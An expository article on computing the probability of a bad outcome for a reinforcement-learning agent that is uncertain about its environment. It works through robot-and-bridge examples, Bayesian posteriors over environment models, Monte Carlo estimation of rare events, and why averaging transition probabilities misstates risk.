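# Judging the risk of an agent's actions when its model of the environment is uncertain

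## Unknown environments, bad events and three meanings of risk

An agent often has to act in an environment it only partly understands. A delivery robot, for example, may not know how slippery a floor is. In model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent holds a probability distribution over possible descriptions of its environment and revises it as data come in. From this distribution, it can compute how likely a proposed action is to end badly. The result is the risk given the agent's beliefs, which can be lower or higher than the risk fixed by how the environment really works. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing the two comes from philosophy and from nuclear engineering around 1980.

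### A robot at a slippery bridge

The usual formal description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). Take a robot that has to carry a parcel over a river, by a footbridge two steps long or by a long detour on the road. The MDP for this problem lists the states the robot can be in (near bank, midspan, far bank, river) and the actions open to it (step, detour). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. Rewards put a number on what happens: say that arriving earns 10 points, each step on the bridge costs 1 and the detour costs 7. Writing q for the probability of slipping on a single step, the transitions are these:

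| State | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Near bank | Step | Midspan (1 − q) or river (q) |
| Near bank | Detour | Far bank (1) |
| Midspan | Step | Far bank (1 − q) or river (q) |

The trip ends at either the far bank or the river. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, regardless of the route to the present state.

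A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a probability for each action in each state, so the policy itself may be random. The horizon, H, is the number of steps under consideration. An environment model, M, fully specifies the transitions and rewards. For this robot, it consists of the table, the points and one specific value of q.

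The bad event is whatever outcome someone wants the probability of. Here it is falling into the river within H steps, and ρ(M, π) stands for its probability when the environment is M and the agent follows π. If M is known, the calculation works backwards from the end. At midspan, with one step left, the probability of a fall is q. From the near bank the robot either slips at once, with probability q, or gets to midspan and slips there:

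ρ(M, π) = q + (1 − q)q = 1 − (1 − q)²

The two-step crossing has a risk of 1.99% when q is 1% and 36% when q is 20%. The detour has a risk of zero in both cases.

At q = 20%, the bridge still yields 4.6 points on average and the detour only 3, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take the bridge, even though it will fall in more than a third of its attempts. To make falls less likely, the designer can add a penalty for falling to the reward, or have the agent track ρ separately and keep it below some limit.

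ρ takes a whole policy as its argument because marking certain states or actions as dangerous, though simpler, is not enough. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) show this in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, where the bad event is becoming unable to return home, as happens when a helicopter crashes while learning. They construct a small MDP in which the same action in the same state belongs both to a policy that is safe at a level of 80% and to one that is certain to end in a trap. The risk of a single action therefore depends on what the agent is assumed to do afterwards. Mitta and colleagues assume that it goes on to choose whatever it currently believes to be safest.

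### Chance and ignorance

So far q was known. Now suppose that a coin comes from a box in which half the coins land heads 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. Someone about to toss it is uncertain for two reasons. First, they do not know which kind of coin they hold. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is true, and data can reduce it. After 100 tosses with 68 heads, they can be practically certain that it is a 70% coin. Second, even a 70% coin has a 30% probability of landing tails on the next toss, and more tosses will not reduce that probability. This is aleatoric uncertainty (engineers mostly write "aleatory"), the uncertainty that remains when the true model is known.

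Before the first toss, the mystery coin has a 50% probability of landing heads, the same as a coin known to be fair. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 58%, because the mystery coin is now more likely to be the 70% coin. For the fair coin, the probability stays at 50% whatever the first toss shows.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same split with the routing system of an automated taxi service. Each morning the system does not know which roads are busy, but it learns as the taxis drive. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings cause random delays however much it learns. The direct route through the city centre is fastest on average, but occasionally bad traffic and a run of red lights coincide and make the journey extremely long. A system that guards against only one of these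 two sources of uncertainty will misjudge how often that happens.

### True risk, belief about the risk, risk given belief

If the bridge has only one step, ρ(M, π) is q. Suppose the robot considers two models of this shorter bridge. In one, the planks are dry and the step fails 1% of the time. In the other, they are greasy and it fails 20% of the time. Given its data, D, the robot assigns a probability of 90% to the dry model and 10% to the greasy one. This distribution over models, given the data, is its posterior.

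The true risk is ρ(M*, π), where M* is the actual environment. It is either 1% or 20%, regardless of the 90% and 10% probabilities the robot assigns to the two possibilities.

The belief about the risk is the distribution of ρ(M, π) when M is drawn from the posterior. For this robot, the risk is 1% with probability 0.9 and 20% with probability 0.1.

The risk given belief is the mean of that distribution:

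E[ρ(M, π) | D] = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

| | If the planks are in fact dry | If the planks are in fact greasy |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 1% | 20% |
| Belief about the risk | 1% (weight 0.9) or 20% (weight 0.1) | 1% (weight 0.9) or 20% (weight 0.1) |
| Risk given belief | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The 2.9% figure is almost three times the true risk on dry planks and about a seventh of the true risk on greasy ones, although the robot has made no mistake in either case.

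Evidence changes only the quantities that involve belief. If the robot watches ten similar robots cross safely, Bayes' rule lowers the weight on the greasy model to about 1.3% and the risk given belief to about 1.2%, but the true risk of crossing doesn't change. Even on a greasy bridge, ten robots in a row will cross safely about 11% of the time. A robot that sees this will become more confident that the bridge is safe, though its true risk is still 20%.

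Papers on safe learning write these quantities similarly. Moldovan and Abbeel use a double expectation, with an inner average over possible outcomes in one environment and an outer average over the belief about environments. If the variable being averaged is 1 when the bad event happens and 0 otherwise, the double expectation is the risk given belief. Mitta and colleagues use one symbol for the true risk and another for a random variable that represents the agent's beliefs about it. They keep the whole random variable because an agent that looks only at its expected value may prefer an action with slightly lower expected risk even when it is much less sure of that action's true risk.

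Suppose there is a second, thoroughly tested bridge on which a step fails 3% of the time. If the robot goes by the mean, it should take the untested bridge at 2.9%, even though there is a one in ten chance that the true risk there is 20%. That choice is correct, though only just, for a single crossing by an agent that cares only about the expected number of falls. Justifying the tested bridge requires a further premise, such as a rule that the true risk must not exceed 5%, or that a whole fleet is about to use the same bridge.

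### Credence as expected chance

Treating an average over models as the probability of falling needs a justification, because no model on the list contains that number. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), by the philosopher David Lewis, is still the usual starting point for one. Lewis separates credence, a reasonable degree of belief, from chance, an objective feature of a single case, such as the chance that a particular tritium atom decays within the year. People can have credences about chances. In one of his examples, you believe to degree 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, to degree 22% that it is 35%, and to degree 51% that it is 80%. Lewis asks how strongly you should then believe that the coin will fall heads.

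0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80% = 62%

If you suppose that a particular hypothesis about the chance of heads is true, your credence in heads should equal the chance it specifies. To get your overall credence, multiply each hypothesis's chance of heads by your credence in that hypothesis, then add the results. The robot's 2.9% is the same kind of sum, with models in place of chance hypotheses.

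Lewis calls the rule behind the first of those steps the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable initial credence function, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and let E be any evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that time. Then C(A | X and E) = x. Admissible evidence bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. A record of 86 heads in 100 earlier tosses is admissible, so someone who remained certain that the coin was fair despite that record should still believe in heads to degree 50%. Testimony from a witness who saw the coin land is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly. Similarly, a log of the robot's earlier slips is admissible, but a photograph of it lying in the river is not. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, a later paper, uses a reliable crystal ball as an example of a source of inadmissible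 evidence, and notes that Lewis eventually gave up the principle for a variant. The original and the variant give practically the same numbers for coins and bridges.

Lewis's principle ties credence to hypotheses about chance, not to the actual chance, so a reasonable robot on greasy planks will have a credence of 2.9%. If the phrase "the chance of A, whatever it is" replaces the number x, the principle seems to require your credence to equal the actual chance, even if you have no idea what that is. Lewis calls this absurd and rejects the substitution because the phrase refers to different numbers in different possible worlds, whereas x is fixed. The principle also doesn't supply the initial credences of 90% and 10%. Lewis requires them to be reasonable but declines to say what makes them so.

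### Probability of frequency

Risk engineers arrived at nearly the same structure through a more practical problem. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) wrote *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* after a long public argument over the safety of nuclear reactors, in which critics asked how far anyone could trust the computed risk curves. In response, they first define "frequency" as the outcome of a repeated experiment, which may be only imagined, and "probability" as a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. They then use frequency to give the probability scale a meaning. A probability of 0.632, for example, is the confidence you would have that a coupon drawn blindly from a basket numbered 1 to 1,000 will be 632 or less.

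Kaplan and Garrick then ask two questions about a coin: what is the probability of heads on the next toss, and what will the frequency of heads be in 10,000 tosses? The answer to the first is a single number. The answer to the second is a curve that shows how probable each possible frequency is, a format they call "probability of frequency". The mean of the curve answers the first question, but the curve can't be recovered from the mean. In the bridge example, the frequency of falls over very many crossings corresponds to the true risk, the curve to the belief about the risk, and the mean of the curve to the risk given belief.

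In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) accepted a single number for one-shot ventures such as a mission to Mars, but thought the curve was the most general and useful format. It lets an analyst make statements like "we are 90% confident that the frequency is no higher than this". The robot can be 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. That sounds much more reassuring than 2.9%, even though both figures describe the same belief, which is a reason to ask for the whole curve.

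Lewis would not accept the engineers' frequency as a definition of chance. A coin with a 50% chance of heads has some chance of producing any frequency of heads, however many times it is tossed, so chance and frequency cannot be the same thing. In a long enough series they will very probably be close, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

Kaplan and Garrick object to the term "true risk". In their example, someone put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was not risky, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer and that "absolute risk", in their words, "always ends up being somebody else's perceived risk". They have a point, because the true risk is available in a computer experiment only through the experimenter who wrote the simulator, and outside the laboratory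 usually nobody has that knowledge. But their own use of Bayes' theorem refers to the probability of the evidence given a value of the "true frequency", so they too need an unknown quantity that belongs to the plant and not to the analyst. Their disagreement with those who use the term "true risk" is about which quantity to call "risk".

### Where ignorance ends and chance begins

Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends partly on who is modelling, although the coin example makes the distinction look firmer. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) treat uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatoric otherwise. Suppose that the planks have patches of ice rather than grease, and that a foot slips exactly when it lands on ice. A robot that cannot see ice would treat the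 20% risk of slipping as chance, but a robot with a thermal camera could reduce its uncertainty by locating the ice. The true risk also depends on how the environment is described. Once the position of the ice is part of the state, the next step has a true risk of nearly 0 or nearly 1. M* therefore has to mean the true environment at a chosen level of detail.

The wind load on a building is random, but Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that engineers' model of that randomness is itself limited by what they know, because they estimate the wind's statistics from historical records. In machine learning, the definitions conflict. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a post from the ICLR conference's blog track, considers a learner whose belief is split between two extreme values of a parameter.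 Under one definition its epistemic uncertainty is then at a maximum, under another it is not, and under a third the answer depends on the training data. A National Academies review of earthquake hazard analysis observed that the amount of epistemic uncertainty varies with the models an analyst selects, and questioned how far users need to separate it from aleatory uncertainty to make decisions.

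They may not need it for a single number about one event. The robot's 2.9% is an average, and it stays the same however people label its components.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen nevertheless recommend sorting uncertainties within a given model, on pragmatic grounds. Sorting shows which of them more data could reduce. Their more important reason is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another. If two robots cross the one-step bridge, each has a risk given belief of 2.9%. Both walk on the same planks, whose condition is uncertain, so their falls are dependent. The probability that both fall is 0.01% if the planks are dry and 4% if they are greasy, which averages 0.41% when weighted by the posterior. An analyst who treated the falls as independent would calculate 0.029², or 0.084%, about a fifth of that.

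## How an agent builds a posterior over environment models

The robot at the one-step bridge considered only two models, one with dry planks and one with greasy planks. With so few models, an agent can update its belief by multiplying each model's prior probability by the probability of the data under that model, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. But the probability that a step fails could be any value, such as 3.7% or 11%, and an agent can't list a model for each one.

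Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, covers both approaches. He uses a short list of candidate models for part of the work because it makes the mathematics considerably simpler, but he finds it more appealing to put a distribution directly on the transition probabilities. His distribution, which he called the multidimensional beta, is now known as the Dirichlet and remains the usual choice for environments with finitely many states.

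### Counting transitions

Take one state and one action, with N possible next states. What the agent doesn't know is a list of probabilities, q₁ to q_N, that add up to 1. Given the list, the next state follows a categorical distribution, like the roll of a loaded die with N sides. A Dirichlet distribution expresses a belief about the list. It has one positive parameter, α_j, for each next state, and its density is proportional to

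q₁^(α₁ − 1) × q₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × q_N^(α_N − 1)

Suppose the agent takes the action and lands in state k. The probability of that outcome was q_k, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by q_k, which raises the exponent of q_k by one. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet distribution, with α_k + 1 in place of α_k. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior stays in the same family. The agent can therefore update its belief by adding one to a counter for every transition it observes, as Mitta and colleagues' agent does at each step of its exploration.

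Writing α₀ for the sum of the parameters, the posterior mean and variance of each transition probability are

E[q_j | D] = α_j / α₀

Var[q_j | D] = α_j(α₀ − α_j) / (α₀²(α₀ + 1))

The variance measures epistemic uncertainty and shrinks as the counts grow. Aleatoric uncertainty sits in the list itself, so it remains.

The robot is now midway across a bridge with a handrail. With each step it can reach the far bank, stumble and stay where it is, or fall into the river. A prior of (1, 1, 1) is flat, meaning that every list of three probabilities is equally plausible. The probability of each outcome then has a mean of 33.3% and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 23.6%. Over ten attempts the robot gets across eight times, stumbles twice and never falls.

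| Next state | Prior parameter | Times observed | Posterior parameter | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far bank | 1 | 8 | 9 | 69.2% | 12.3% |
| Midspan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 23.1% | 11.3% |
| River | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7.7% | 7.1% |

The robot assigns a 7.7% probability to a fall, although it has never seen one, because its prior counts as three imaginary observations, one of which was a fall. After 100 attempts without a fall, this probability would drop to 1/103, or about 1%.

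With only ten attempts, though, the choice of prior matters a great deal. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) uses a parameter of 1/N per next state in one of its test problems. Replacing each 1 in the robot's prior with 1/3 gives a fall a mean probability of 3.0% after the same ten attempts. If the designer had set a limit of 5%, the robot could cross under one prior but not the other, and ten observations are too few to show which prior is better. Silver gives a method for fitting the prior's parameters to a particular process by least squares, but somebody still has to supply the judgements to fit.

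A belief about the whole environment needs one Dirichlet distribution for every pair of a state and an action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), describes the common assumption that these distributions are independent. The posterior over environment models is then their product, and the agent can draw a complete model by drawing one list of probabilities per pair. The survey treats rewards as known at first, though an agent can hold a posterior over those too. The order of the observations doesn't affect the posterior. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) calls the Dirichlet parameters sufficient statistics for the agent's belief, so an agent can discard the log of its experience and keep only the counts.

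### Learning about a cliff before reaching it

Assuming independence keeps the arithmetic easy, but it's an odd assumption about a physical place. Suppose a plateau has 100 squares, one of them at the edge of a cliff, and a robot takes 1,000 steps on the other 99 without falling. Its parameters for stepping forward from the edge are still (1, 1, 1), as they were at the start, so it estimates a one-in-three chance of a fall there. It gives the same estimate for any ordinary square it hasn't tried, because its safe steps elsewhere don't affect that estimate. It can't learn that the edge is more dangerous without going there.

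Mitta and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting their agent observe which states within a set number of steps are unsafe, so it would see the drop before reaching it. But the chance of slipping over the drop from the last square is a transition probability, which the agent still has to learn from the transitions it counts on that square.

The other solution is to correlate beliefs about different states, so that evidence about one shifts the belief about another. The dry and greasy models already do this, because the planks all share one condition. If the first step on the two-step bridge goes well, the weight on greasy planks falls from 10% to 8.2%, and the probability of falling on the second step drops from 2.9% to 2.6%. A robot with separate counts for each plank would learn nothing about the second plank from the first. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues mention parameter tying as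 a simple remedy within the counting model. Several transitions share a single posterior, so every plank would add to the same set of counts.

Guez and colleagues test a more elaborate structure, an infinite grid in which some cells hold a reward. Each row and each column has its own unknown parameter, and the probability of a reward in a cell is the product of its row's and column's parameters. Finding a reward therefore raises the agent's estimate of the probability of reward in the rest of that row and column, including cells it has never visited. Simple counting no longer gives the posterior, so Guez and colleagues approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that samples possible parameter values, drawing the more plausible ones more often.

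They also ran the agent with a wrong prior, in which the row and column parameters were swapped. Over 50 sampled grids, this agent collected less reward on average in its first 200 steps than an agent with the correct prior. An agent with correlated beliefs uses what it observes in one place to infer what other places are like, so a wrong prior leads it to wrong conclusions about places it hasn't visited.

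### Continuous environments

If a state consists of positions and speeds, a robot will practically never be in exactly the same state twice, and counting breaks down. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such an environment as

x′ = f*(x, a) + w

Here x is the current state, a is the action and x′ is the next state. The function f* is fixed but unknown, so uncertainty about it is epistemic. The term w is random noise, which is aleatoric. The agent needs a posterior over functions, and the standard way to get one is with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution.

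A mean and a kernel specify the agent's prior over f*. The prior mean, μ(z), is the agent's best guess at f* for an input z = (x, a) before it has any data of its own. Vignola and colleagues suggest taking it from a simulator or an existing dataset. The kernel, k(z, z′), is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. When it is large, an unexpected observation at one input changes what the agent expects at the other.

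After a set of measurements, the posterior mean and variance at a new input z are

μₙ(z) = μ(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − μ(Z))

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

In these formulas, y lists the observed outcomes and μ(Z) lists the prior guesses for them. K contains the kernel values for every pair of measured inputs, and k(z) contains the kernel values between z and each measured input. The noise variance is σ², and I is the identity matrix. If the state has several coordinates, Vignola and colleagues fit a separate process to each.

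With a single measurement y₁ at z₁, the matrices turn into ordinary numbers:

μ₁(z) = μ(z) + k(z, z₁) / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ²) × (y₁ − μ(z₁))

σ₁²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, z₁)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ²)

Suppose a wheeled robot has to predict how far it will skid past its intended stopping point at various places on a warehouse floor. Its prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm everywhere. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 cm. The kernel is 100 × exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two places in metres. The robot brakes once and skids 20 cm.

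| Distance from the measured place | Expected skid | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 16.0 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 1 m | 9.7 cm | 8.4 cm |
| 3 m | 0.2 cm | 10.0 cm |

Where the robot measured the skid, its estimate stays below 20 cm because some of the measured skid may have been noise. A metre away, it expects somewhat more skidding than it did before the measurement, and at three metres its estimate is almost the same as its prior.

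All of this depends on the kernel, which encodes an assumption that floors change gradually, over distances of about a metre. The formula for the variance does not include the observed skid, y₁, so the standard deviations in the table would be the same if the robot had skidded 2 m. With the kernel held fixed, a small standard deviation means only that there are measurements nearby, and it can be small even if the kernel is wrong.

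Vignola and colleagues assume that the difference between f* and the prior mean belongs to a space of functions defined by the kernel, and that its norm in that space is at most a known bound B. The norm indicates how smooth a function is with respect to the kernel. Under this smoothness assumption and Gaussian noise, the true function lies within a stated multiple of σₙ(z) from μₙ(z) with high probability, simultaneously for all inputs and after every episode. The multiple grows with B, so a designer who is unsure how irregular the environment is must choose a larger B and accept wider intervals. For high-dimensional problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks.

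The cliff is a hard test for any assumption of this kind. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, let a rover explore unknown terrain using a Gaussian process over how safe each place is, so that it can judge places it hasn't visited from measurements nearby. They call the task impossible without prior knowledge, "e.g., if the safety feature is discontinuous", and a cliff is close to such a discontinuity. A rover with a suitable kernel will grow cautious some way back from the edge if the ground steepens towards it, but if the ground is level right up to a sheer drop, each level metre makes the rover more confident about the next one.

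### Putting the belief into the state

An agent that plans several steps ahead also has to reckon with what it will learn on the way. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) does this by adding the agent's history to the state. The history, h, is the sequence of states and actions so far. Together with the prior it fixes the posterior, so the belief, or the table of counts, can stand in for it. Rewards stay as they were, and the transition rule averages over the posterior:

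P⁺((s′, has′) | (s, h), a) = ∫ P_M(s′ | s, a) p(M | h) dM

P_M(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the next state under model M, p(M | h) is the posterior, and has′ is the history h with the latest action a and state s′ appended. On the two-step bridge, the rule gives a 2.9% probability of a fall from the near bank and 2.6% from midspan, because a robot at midspan has already taken one safe step. In the counting model, the integral equals α_j / α₀. With counts of (9, 3, 1), the robot stumbles with probability 3/13, and if it does, its new state is midspan with counts of (9, 4, 1).

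The agent doesn't know M*, but it knows this larger process completely, since the transitions follow from the prior and Bayes' rule, so it can plan in it as in any other MDP. A policy that maximises expected reward there is called Bayes-optimal. It takes an action to gain information exactly when the reward it expects from using that information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it. The policy is optimal relative to the prior. As Guez and colleagues note, it can't be expected to do better in the real environment than a policy computed with full knowledge of M*.

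The idea is older than reinforcement learning as a field. Bellman and Kalaba's *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* set out to give a mathematical foundation to what they called adaptive processes, which they found in statistics, operations research and control engineering. They also published *A Mathematical Theory of Adaptive Control Processes* (1959) on the same subject. Silver's main decision problem was similar, in that an analyst may pay for observations of a process before deciding whether to use it. Martin's book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) also began as an MIT thesis. Guez and colleagues take their formulation from Martin and from Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002), a dissertation on computing solutions to Bayes-adaptive problems.

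The main obstacle was computation. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, had already called the general problem intractable. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that, if any state can follow any other, |S|ᵗ augmented states are reachable after t steps, where |S| is the number of ordinary states. With ten states and ten steps, that is ten billion. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) points out that an exact solution exists for a finite horizon from any given starting point, but this helps only if the horizon is very short. The agent also has to recompute its belief at each augmented state, and for correlated priors like the one on the infinite grid, even a single update takes a lot of computation.

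Guez and colleagues' algorithm, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), avoids most of that work. It draws one model from the current posterior and simulates one possible future in it. It repeats this many times, devoting more simulations to actions that look promising. It doesn't update the belief inside a simulation because it doesn't need to. Suppose it draws 1,000 models of the bridge, 900 dry and 100 greasy. On average, the agent survives the first step in 891 of the dry simulations and 80 of the greasy ones. Of the simulations in which it reaches midspan, 8.2% are greasy, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives.

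BAMCP provably converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. On a ten-by-ten grid with a single rewarding square, it earned 32.7 on average, against 21.8 for the best rival algorithm. Sampling only the transition probabilities that a simulation used made it 35 times faster on a maze. Researchers still tackle the problem with this kind of sampling. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) extends BAMCP to tasks written in a formal logic, and *VariBASed* (2026) combines learned approximations of the belief with another sampling method, sequential Monte Carlo.

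The agent can plan with much less computation if it averages the transition probabilities under its current posterior and holds them fixed while it plans. *EUBRL* (2025) describes this shortcut as simple yet effective. On the two-step bridge, the agent would use 2.9% for both steps, ignoring anything it could learn on the first step about the risk of the second.

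## From the posterior to the probability of a bad event

The agent now has a distribution over environment models, and each model M gives the bad event a probability, ρ(M, π). To combine these into one probability, split the bad event up according to which model is true:

P(bad event | D, π) = ∫ P(bad event | M, D, π) p(M | D) dM

Once M is known, the old data carry no further information about the next crossing, because M already fixes the chance of every transition. The first factor in the integral is therefore ρ(M, π), and the result is the risk given belief:

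E[ρ(M, π) | D] = ∫ ρ(M, π) p(M | D) dM

With only a dry and a greasy model, the integral is the two-term sum that came to 2.9%. With a continuous range of models, the integral occasionally has a simple solution. If a robot starts with a flat prior over its probability of slipping on a step and then takes n steps without a slip, its probability of slipping at least once in the next H steps is H / (n + H + 1). After 98 safe steps, the risk over the next 100 is 100/199, or about 50%.

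The policy has to be the same for every model in the integral, because it can react to what the agent observes but not to M itself. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely environments, in which a robot can leave its starting point, S, for B. In one environment the way back leads through U, and in the other it leads through L. A way back certainly exists, but the robot doesn't know which one it is, so they consider the trip unsafe. A designer who found the best way back for each model separately and then averaged the risks would get zero, which is the risk for a robot that learns the true model on arrival at B.

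### Drawing models at random

For most environments, nobody can solve the integral exactly. The Monte Carlo method approximates it in three steps:

1. Draw a model from the posterior.
2. Find the risk of the policy in that model, either by working backwards from the horizon, as on the two-step bridge, or by simulating the policy and recording whether the bad event happens.
3. Repeat many times and average the results.

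If step 2 computes ρ exactly, a histogram of the results approximates the belief about the risk. For the one-step bridge, the histogram has a bar at 1% with about nine tenths of the draws and a bar at 20% with the rest. The designer can read off the mean, the quantiles and other summaries that a decision might depend on.

If step 2 is a single simulation, each result is either 0 or 1. The average still approaches 2.9%, but the histogram now has one bar at 0 and one at 1, and nobody can tell from it how much the risk differs between models. Running several simulations in each drawn model helps, though chance still blurs the picture. With 20 simulations per model, about 18% of the dry bridges will produce at least one fall, and so an apparent risk of 5% or more. For k simulations per model, the variance of the histogram is

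Var[ρ(M, π) | D] + E[ρ(M, π)(1 − ρ(M, π)) | D] / k

The first term is epistemic and should count toward the agent's uncertainty about the risk. The second is aleatoric, and including it overstates that uncertainty. A designer who wants only the mean should still draw a new model for every simulation, as Guez and colleagues do in BAMCP, because the same number of simulations then covers more models.

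### How many draws a rare event needs

Suppose the risk given belief is p, and each of N simulations uses a newly drawn model. The standard error of the average is √(p(1 − p)/N). When p is small, reducing this error to a tenth of p takes about 100/p simulations.

| Risk given belief | Simulations needed for a standard error of a tenth of the risk | Chance of seeing no bad event in 1,000 simulations |
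|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 3,350 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 99.9% |

Guez and colleagues ran BAMCP with between 10 and 10,000 simulations. Even if all 10,000 simulations tried the same action, they would miss a 1-in-10,000 harm about 37% of the time. The researchers wanted to collect reward on benchmark problems, where such a rare outcome seldom matters, but a planner that has to rule out a rare catastrophe can't rely on so few simulations.

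Computing ρ exactly in each drawn model removes the part of the error that comes from chance within the model. On the one-step bridge, about 390 draws are then as accurate as 3,350 simulations. But exact computation does not help when the danger exists only in improbable models. Suppose the bridge has a 1 in 10,000 probability of being rotten and certain to collapse, and is otherwise perfectly sound. The risk in each drawn model is then 0 or 1, which a single simulation would also give, so the designer still needs about a million draws.

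Importance sampling can reduce the number of draws needed. The designer draws dangerous models more often than the posterior would, and compensates by weighting each draw by its posterior probability divided by the probability of drawing it. If half the drawn models have a rotten bridge, each of those gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and 100 draws are enough for the same precision. In an earlier workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel propose importance sampling for cases where an average over models has no closed form. They add that with one computer per draw, the calculation takes hardly longer than a single draw. However, the designer has to know which models to draw more often. If the sampling scheme concentrates on the wrong ones and the draws miss the rotten bridge, the estimate will be too low, and the designer won't be able to tell from the draws.

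### Why the mean model gives the wrong risk

A simpler method is to average the transition probabilities once and compute a single risk from the resulting mean model. This gives the right answer for a one-step bridge, but over several steps the computed risk can be too high or too low.

Suppose a bridge is ten steps long and its planks are equally likely to be good, and never fail, or bad, and fail with a probability of 0.2 at each step. The risk of a fall is 0 on good planks and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893 on bad ones, so the risk given belief is 0.446. In the mean model, every step fails with a probability of 0.1, so the risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651.

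Now suppose the robot has crossed and its only way home is through a gate. The gate either always opens or never opens, again with equal probability, and the robot will try it ten times. The robot's chance of being stranded is 0.5, since a gate that never opens will fail all ten times. In the mean model, the gate opens at random on half of all attempts, so the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The mean model understates this risk by a factor of about 500.

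In the mean model, the ten attempts are independent. Under the agent's belief, they all depend on the same unknown fact, so failures tend to occur together. This makes a fall from the bridge less likely than in the mean model, because one failure is enough for a fall and further failures on the same planks add nothing. It makes the robot at the gate more likely to be stranded, because that happens only if every attempt fails.

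Whether the mean model overstates or understates the risk depends on the shape of the risk as a function of the unknown probability. On the bridge, the risk is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, which rises steeply and then flattens out. This curve is concave, meaning that the average of its heights at two points is lower than its height halfway between them. The mean model uses the height halfway between, so it overstates the risk. At the gate, the chance of being stranded is (1 − r)¹⁰, where r is the probability that the gate opens. This curve is convex, meaning that it bends the other way, so the mean model understates the risk. The general rule is Jensen's inequality. For a single step, the curve is a straight line and the mean model gives the correct risk.

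The error grows with the spread of the belief and the bend in the curve, and a Taylor approximation can estimate it from these two quantities. The error also depends on the horizon. After 98 safe steps under a flat prior, the mean probability of slipping is 1% per step. The mean model gives a risk of 9.6% over the next ten steps, close to the correct 9.2%, but it gives 63% over the next hundred, when the correct figure is 50%.

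If the robot can survive one slip in ten steps but not two, the risk as a function of the slip probability is convex below 1/9 and concave above it. When the slip probability is equally likely to be 0 or 10%, the mean model gives a risk of 8.6%, but the correct figure is 13.2%. When it is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the mean model gives 62%, but the correct figure is 56%. The bad event and the policy are the same in both cases, so a designer can't establish from them alone that the mean model will always overestimate the risk.

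The mean model gives exactly the right risk, however, if the unknown probabilities are independent and no path uses the same one twice, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. A robot that keeps separate counts for each of ten planks, and steps on each plank once, can therefore calculate its risk from the mean model. But the mean model gives the wrong risk for the correlated beliefs that let a robot learn about a cliff before reaching it.

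### Updating the belief during the calculation

The mean model goes wrong because it holds the belief fixed. An agent can work with average transition probabilities one step at a time and still get the exact risk, provided it updates its belief after every simulated step. On the ten-step bridge, each safe step makes the bad planks less likely, so the next step is less likely to fail:

| Step | Probability of bad planks before the step | Probability that the step fails | Risk up to and including this step | Same risk in the mean model |
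|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 8.9% | 18% | 19% |
| 3 | 39.0% | 7.8% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 29.1% | 5.8% | 33.6% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 2.4% | 44.6% | 65.1% |

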